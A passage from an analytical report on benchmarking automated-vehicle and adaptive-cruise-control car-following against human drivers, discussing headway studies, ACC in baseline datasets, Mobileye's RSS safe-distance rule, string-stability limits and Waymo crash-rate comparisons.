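| Aramrattana and colleagues, main motorway | No | Longer gaps, fewer lane changes | 3.0 → 3.5 s |
| Aramrattana and colleagues, on-ramps | No | Longer gaps, fewer lane changes | 2.3 → 1.3 s |
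| de Zwart and colleagues, simulator | No | Shorter gaps, faster reactions | 2.09 → 1.35 s |
| Wen and colleagues, Waymo recordings | Yes | Waymo's ordinary driving | 2.38 → 2.23 s |

Away from the on-ramps, the simulator drivers adjusted their following gaps towards those of the AVs around them. The on-ramp result was the opposite, but the right-hand lane was more congested in that scenario, which may have pushed drivers closer together. Much of the disagreement between studies therefore seems to come from differences in AV behaviour and congestion.

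In recordings from Lyft's AVs, people also followed AVs more closely than human-driven cars. *Beyond behavioural change* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested three explanations that require no change in the driver: different traffic conditions during recording, steadier driving by the AVs, and other differences in how AVs drive. All three contributed to the closer following. Drivers may also have changed their behaviour, but a raw difference such as Wen and colleagues' 0.15 seconds does not measure that change.

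Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps*, found a change in the opposite direction with a similar cause. They tested 63 drivers in virtual reality and raised the share of automated trucks in the simulated traffic from 20% to 80%. The share of following time spent at gaps under 1.5 seconds fell from 28.5% to 18.1% because drivers kept longer gaps behind trucks throughout, and the time they spent behind one rose from 8% to 48%. Their gaps behind each type of vehicle did not change, so the fall does not show that they became more cautious.

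All the trucks were automated, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of automation from that of truck size. Earlier road studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that people followed trucks more closely than cars, so even the direction of the effect may not carry over. Chen and colleagues also warn against taking absolute values from simulators. People in headsets typically judge distances to be about three quarters of the depicted distance, and the structure of car-following models fitted in simulators transfers to the road, but their parameter values do not.

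### Cutting in and running into the back

Drivers might take more risks in front of an AV because they expect it to give way. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in Waymo's road recordings. The median gap was 7.58 metres in 706 cut-ins ahead of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in 3,172 cut-ins ahead of human-driven vehicles. A difference remained when they compared cut-ins at similar speeds. But 9.1% of the gaps in front of the AV were under 5 metres, compared with 14.4% of those in front of human-driven vehicles.

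Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the AV, partly because the speed differences were larger. But by their definition, a positive difference means that the car cutting in was faster. It was typically 6.9 km/h faster than the AV, so the gap grew by 1.9 metres every second, and a driver who is pulling away can safely accept less room. The distances are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during a cut-in ahead of the AV is 12.1 metres, yet the smallest distance cannot exceed the distance at entry. Until this inconsistency is resolved, the two-metre difference is weak evidence of risk-taking. Their review also says that Soni and colleagues found shorter following gaps, but that experiment did not find them.

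Crash records give some reassurance about how people drive behind automated vehicles. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas and years, counting only crashes serious enough to report to the police. Per mile, the Waymo cars were rear-ended 40% less often than human-driven cars and rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often.

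These two figures show how being hit from behind can account for most AV crash reports without being unusually common. If a human-driven car were hit from behind once and hit the vehicle ahead once over some distance, the AV would be hit 0.6 times and hit the vehicle ahead 0.09 times. Being hit would then make up 87% of the AV's rear-end crashes, compared with half of the human driver's. The lower rate of being hit does not show that people leave AVs more room, because smoother braking by the AV could compensate for a driver who follows too closely.

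### Driver assistance in "human" recordings

Data used as a human baseline can also include cars using ACC, even when no AVs are on the road. *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* (2025) classes NGSIM, highD and exiD (another motorway dataset) as human-driven. That is nearly right for NGSIM, since few cars had ACC in 2005. By 2018, when highD appeared, ACC was available on ordinary production cars, including the seven models that Gunter's team tested.

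These overhead recordings show where each car is but not whether the driver or ACC controls its speed, so they cannot be used to measure the share of driving done with ACC. Surveys of ACC ownership or experience would not provide that figure either. For example, 9 of the 18 participants in Soni and colleagues' study had used ACC, but this does not show how many kilometres they drove with it on.

Even a small share of cars using ACC in a traffic sample can shift the upper limit of the range treated as human. Suppose human time gaps are normally distributed with a mean of 1.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.4, so the 95th percentile is 2.06 seconds. If 5% of the cars in the sample use ACC with a gap of exactly 2.2 seconds, the mean rises only to 1.44 seconds, but the 95th percentile rises to 2.2. A new controller with a 2.2-second setting would then fall within the "human" range only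 because the sample included ACC cars.

If some of the following cars were using ACC, comparing people behind AVs with people behind human-driven cars would also understate any real change in human behaviour. A standard ACC system responds to the leader's distance and speed, whether the leader is automated or driven by a person.

Researchers can record whether adaptive cruise control (ACC) is on in cars they equip themselves, or ask the driver to switch it off. With camera data, they would have to infer whether ACC was on. They could, for example, fit the cruise-control law to each vehicle's track and flag the tracks it reproduces almost exactly, since human drivers wander from their usual gap for seconds at a time. The tracks from I-24 MOTION might be long enough for this, but those from highD probably are not.

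Filtering out ACC cars can bias the sample even when the filter works fairly well. Suppose 100 of 1,000 cars are on ACC, and a filter flags 90 of them but also flags 90 of the 900 human drivers. Removing the flagged cars leaves 820, of which 10 (1.2%) are on ACC. But the 90 human drivers removed are the steadiest in the sample, so the remaining recordings overstate how much human driving varies. Researchers could fit the car-following law with and without the flagged tracks and report both results.

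### Other roads and other decades

Older traffic recordings are mostly free of automated vehicles' influence on human drivers, but they may not represent current traffic. The NGSIM data from Interstate 80, for example, were recorded on a short stretch of one Californian freeway in 2005. Fitting a car-following model to these data does not show whether the model also describes driving on a German motorway or on the same freeway twenty years later.

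Published average time gaps vary widely. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) gives a mean of 1.42 seconds for motorway following, while Wen and colleagues give 2.38 seconds for people following human-driven cars. Chen and colleagues' simulator drivers averaged 3.25 seconds in the traffic with the fewest trucks.

Some of this variation arises because studies define following differently. Soni and colleagues excluded time gaps above 6 seconds, *Modeling Headway in Heterogeneous and Mixed Traffic Flow* kept those from 0.5 to 25 seconds, and Chen and colleagues counted any leader within 200 metres (8 seconds at 25 metres per second). Using one study's definition for the human baseline and another's for the controller could create a difference of a second or more between the two. Fitted parameters can also depend on the traffic environment, according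 to *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic*.

The driving population also changes, which can shift the average T. In Reddy and colleagues' simulator, drivers over 70 had a T about 0.9 seconds longer than those aged 25 to 45. If the older group's share of traffic rose by ten percentage points at the younger group's expense, the average T would rise by about 0.09 seconds. That is a larger change than the 0.058-second reduction that another simulator study in their review found among people driving next to a lane reserved for AVs.

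### A frozen baseline or an updated one

An assessor can keep the baseline fixed, using one car-following model fitted to one set of recordings, or update it as new recordings arrive. A fixed baseline lets the assessor judge controllers from different years by the same standard. But if the fixed model also controls the simulated traffic, new controllers will be tested against outdated human driving.

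A weakness of most mixed-traffic simulations is that they don't change the human model for people following AVs. Reddy and colleagues found only two that did. Both used a longer following gap, in one case 2.4 seconds instead of 1.8, without data to support it. The road recordings suggest that people leave shorter gaps behind AVs.

Small changes in time gap can matter near the threshold of string stability. In the earlier example, that threshold was about 1.7 seconds. Simulated drivers who kept a gap of 1.75 seconds would damp a slow wave, while those who kept 1.6 seconds would amplify it.

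An updated baseline avoids that problem but can drift with the vehicles it is used to judge. Suppose a rule allows AVs to follow at 90% of the average human time gap, manufacturers use the whole allowance, and human drivers close 30% of the difference between their own gap and the AVs' each year. If the regulator updates the baseline every year, the human average falls by 3% a year, from 1.5 seconds to 1.11 after ten years, and every controller passes. If the baseline were frozen at 1.5 seconds, the AVs would stay at 1.35 and would not draw human drivers below that. These rates are invented, but simulator drivers did move towards the AVs' gaps, which suggests that such a loop is possible.

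Whether to update or freeze a human model can depend on which of the uses in the first section it serves. Simulated traffic should be updated, because a controller has to cope with today's drivers. A pass mark is better frozen, so that it loosens only if a regulator decides it should.

Regulators would still need to know whether drivers' behaviour had changed or only the traffic around them. To find out, researchers could repeat the same car-following experiment every few years with ACC off, keeping the lead car's speed programme and the mix of drivers' ages the same. If T varies between drivers with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds, each round would need about 250 drivers to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.1 seconds. That is four times as many drivers as Chen and colleagues tested.

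## Standards that need no model of a human driver

A regulator could avoid choosing between models of human driving by setting a minimum safe distance, limiting how much vehicles may amplify disturbances, or counting crashes. These methods do not require an acceleration law fitted to human driving, but they all depend on human data at some point.

### A fixed safe distance

The driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a rule called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, start from a bad case. The leader suddenly brakes hard. The follower speeds up until it responds, then brakes less hard than the leader. The safe distance is the smallest gap at which they do not collide:

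safe distance = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² / (2 × b_r) − v_f² / (2 × b_f)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the follower (the rear car) and the leader (the front car), ρ is the follower's response time, and a is the follower's greatest acceleration during that time. The leader brakes no harder than b_f, and the follower brakes at b_r or harder after the response time. A negative result counts as zero.

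For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the response time is 1 second, and a, b_r and b_f are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the follower covers 21 metres before it brakes and 22² / 8 = 60.5 metres while braking. The leader stops in 25 metres, so the safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The fitted human law from earlier gives an equilibrium gap of 34.3 metres at this speed. With five-metre cars, a lane carries about 1,830 vehicles an hour at the human gap and 1,170 at the RSS distance, a loss of 36%. But other assumptions give very different distances:

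| Response time (s) | Follower's braking b_r (m/s²) | Leader's braking b_f (m/s²) | Safe distance (m) | Flow (vehicles/h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 4 | 8 | 56.5 | 1,170 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 6 | 48.2 | 1,350 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 8 | 36.3 | 1,740 |
| 1.0 | 8 | 8 | 26.3 | 2,300 |
| 0.3 | 8 | 8 | 7.6 | 5,710 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 4 | 92.0 | 740 |

The last row halves both braking values from the first, as a wet road might. If the regulator assumed that the follower brakes at 6.3 instead of 4, the rule would allow the human gap. The same driver can therefore pass or fail depending on the braking value the regulator assumes.

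Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a higher b_f covers more real emergencies but makes driving more defensive. If the leader could stop instantly, the follower in the example would need a gap of 81.5 metres. They want regulators to set the values, and suggest separate ones for human and robotic drivers and for wet or icy roads. In mixed traffic, many of the cars ahead have human drivers, so a reasonable b_f depends on how hard people brake. The rule is also an interpretation of the legal duty to take reasonable care, which is a standard of human conduct.

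When the gap becomes unsafe, the rule requires the follower to respond within the response time and then brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. A follower that always does this will provably never hit its leader from behind, as long as the leader brakes no harder than b_f and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) explains that at a safe distance, the car may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. The rule can therefore supervise a learned controller without anyone having to understand the controller's decisions.

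The proof assumes that sensors and brakes work and that the leader brakes no harder than b_f. If the regulator sets b_f at 6 and the leader brakes at 8, a follower 48.2 metres behind that responds no better than the rule requires will hit it at about 8 metres per second. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) describes a less obvious problem when the follower has the better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, but they may collide before then. With b_r at 8 and b_f at 4, the formula gives a gap of 1.25 metres in the example, but the follower needs 7.5. The original proof assumes that b_r is smaller than b_f, so a regulator who set b_r above b_f for robotic cars would have to check this case separately.

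RSS also does little to protect the traffic behind. A car that brakes for a shadow complies with the rule as long as it brakes no harder than b_f, because the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018) addresses part of this problem with a version for driver assistance in which braking builds up gradually. Gradual braking takes more room. With no response time, the follower in the example needs 25 metres if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared immediately, and 34.8 metres if it takes a second to build up to that level.

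They prefer this early, gentle braking to emergency systems that wait until the time to collision is short. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows one travelling at 9.99, a 2-second threshold would let the gap shrink to 2 centimetres before the emergency system braked. The first Regulation 157 model uses the same threshold for cut-ins. Their estimate that the new system would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes is less persuasive, because it assumes that the system fails in fewer than 1% of dangerous situations.

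### A limit on amplification

A regulator could instead require that a vehicle's speed never swing more than its leader's, however long each swing lasts. For the cruise-control law without delay, this is the same as requiring a stability sum of at least 1.

*Adaptive Estimation-Based Safety-Critical Cruise Control of Vehicular Platoons* (2023) reports a small test of this kind. The leader's speed swung by 0.2 metres per second, and the speeds of the three automated followers swung by 0.107, 0.061 and 0.037 metres per second. Each follower's swing was between 53% and 61% of that of the vehicle ahead. The followers clearly passed, but the test covered only one length and size of swing.

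A regulatory test would therefore need to cover short and long speed swings, small and large ones, and every gap setting the driver can choose. It would also need precise measurement, because a vehicle that enlarges a swing of 2 metres per second by 1.3% adds only 0.026 metres per second. After ten identical vehicles, the increase is about 0.28 metres per second, which is much easier to detect. An assessor with only one vehicle could record its speed, have the lead car replay the recording, and repeat this ten times.

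A manufacturer can often pass the test by making the vehicle keep a longer gap. *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems* mentions an experiment with human-driven and ACC cars in which traffic became noticeably smoother when one car used ACC with a long time gap. But if every vehicle kept a longer gap, the road would carry less traffic. With the earlier settings of k₁ = 0.1 and k₂ = 0.5, a vehicle needs a time gap of about 1.7 seconds to pass the test. To pass at 1 second, k₂ has to rise to 0.95, so the vehicle responds almost twice as strongly to a speed difference.

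With a delay added to the earlier derivation, this law avoids amplification only if the time gap is at least about twice the delay. A system that takes half a second to respond could not pass at a time gap much below 1 second, however its makers tuned it. A regulator who required both short gaps and no amplification would therefore be requiring faster sensors and brakes as well as better software.

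ISO 15622, an international standard for ACC, sets a minimum gap. According to *Generating Automotive Code* (2025), the gap must be at least the larger of a fixed clearance and a minimum time gap multiplied by the speed. A car can keep this minimum gap and still amplify every slow swing in speed. The team that tested ten ACC cars at ZalaZONE has proposed functional requirements to ensure string stability.

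At least one regulation, UN Regulation 171, now covers string stability. It applies to driver assistance that controls both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. UNECE's *UN R171* (2024) lists an adopted set of amendments whose stated purposes include "ensuring maintaining string stability". The summary gives no threshold or test, and the strength of the requirement also depends on its wording. In UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), "shall" marks a requirement that the system must always meet, "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it cannot, and "shall be designed to" marks a requirement that assessors can check more easily in the design than on the road. If the string stability requirement uses that last wording, a manufacturer might be able to rely on a calculation instead of a measured result.

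The regulation's definition covers neither cars with ACC but no steering assistance nor AVs. Connected Automated Driving lists the main features of the new global rules on AVs, and a limit on amplification is not among them, though a manufacturer could still address traffic waves in its documented argument that the system is safe.

A limit of this kind needs no human data if every vehicle must meet it on its own. The regulator would need human data to relax the limit to whatever human drivers achieve, or to work out what share of vehicles must be well-behaved AVs to stabilise a road. *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) looks for the smallest such share on a ring road, using less strict conditions than earlier methods. If each human driver enlarged a slow swing by 0.2% and each AV reduced it by 1%, about one vehicle in six would have to be an AV. The share would rise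 to about half if each human driver enlarged the swing by 1%.

### Counting crashes

Crash rates measure safety more directly than gaps or speed swings do. The previous section's comparison of police-reportable crashes comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, published on 23 July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. The main result was that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers.

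Teoh and colleagues began with 1,692 reports that AV companies had filed with the US regulator, covering July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, happened with the automation off, or were not really crashes, along with two that had missing descriptions. For the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the cost of the AV's sensors. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

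The data on human drivers came from police-reported crashes and official mileage estimates for the same urban areas and years. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not operate during the study.

| Area | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 |
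| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is 60% to 75%. Waymo and human drivers divided their miles differently between the cities, but this hardly affects the result. At the human rate in each city, Waymo's miles would have produced about 192 crashes, so Waymo's 64 crashes are still 67% fewer.

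The choice of which crashes to count matters much more. Of the 64 crashes, 39 were "maybe" cases. Waymo's rate would be 88% below the human rate without them, and 83% above it if all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample counted. The second comparison would be unfair, because companies had to report even minor contact, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Including the "maybe" cases raises Waymo's rate, which makes the finding that it is still below the human rate more credible.

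The study has other limits. The human mileage covers whole urban areas, while Waymo served only parts of them. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human crashes, and there are no mileage figures by speed limit to correct for this. Injury crashes were 81% less common per mile, but 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Results for particular crash types are based on small numbers. For example, Waymo's 40% lower rate of being hit from behind is based on 13 crashes, with a confidence interval from 65% lower to 3% higher. The study excludes freeways, so it provides no evidence about car following on them.

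The human comparison group includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider this a fair way to compare AVs with how people actually drive, but point out that an AV that crashes less often than this group is not necessarily safe. To compare AVs with attentive drivers, a regulator would have to estimate how often attentive drivers crash per mile, and police records do not show how many miles those drivers travel.

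### Why rare crashes need so many miles

Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the study, but this is weak evidence that they cause fewer deaths. The human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would average 1.1 fatal crashes in their 50 million miles and have a 33% chance of none. It would take about 136 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95% confident that the cars' rate was below the human one. If their true rate were half the human rate, they would probably have some fatal crashes over that distance, and a study would need roughly 800 million miles for an 80% chance of showing an improvement.

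Stricter safety targets require far more test driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the human rate at one fatal accident per million hours of driving. They calculate that, at 30 mph, an AV would have to drive 30 million miles to show that it matched that rate and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. These figures are minimums, because a vehicle that averages one fatal accident in 30 million miles has about a 37% chance of covering that distance without one. The researchers add that any change to the planning software could introduce a new fault, so the count would have to start again.

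Less severe crashes accumulate faster, and Waymo's mileage has grown quickly since the study period. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) reports a more recent figure from the company, but it covers only serious crashes, so it does not show an improvement on the 68% in the IIHS study.

In *Towards Modeling Driver Performance Within Crash-Relevant Scenarios as Virtual Reference*, Weber, Eckstein and colleagues judge road testing alone too expensive as proof and recommend simulated conflicts with a reference driver. A regulator who cannot wait for enough road miles may therefore still need a model of a human driver. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue, however, that a simulator validated with one driving policy may be wrong about another. A new policy might occasionally confuse human drivers, and the simulator may not include their reaction.

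Crash rates would miss the jams a vehicle causes, however many miles it drove. If a vehicle starts a wave that delays 200 drivers by 30 seconds each, they lose 100 minutes in total, but the delay doesn't affect the vehicle's crash rate. A collision further back that the wave helped to cause does not count against that vehicle either. If people were driving the cars that collided, the crash raises the human rate, which makes an AV that started the wave look slightly safer by comparison.
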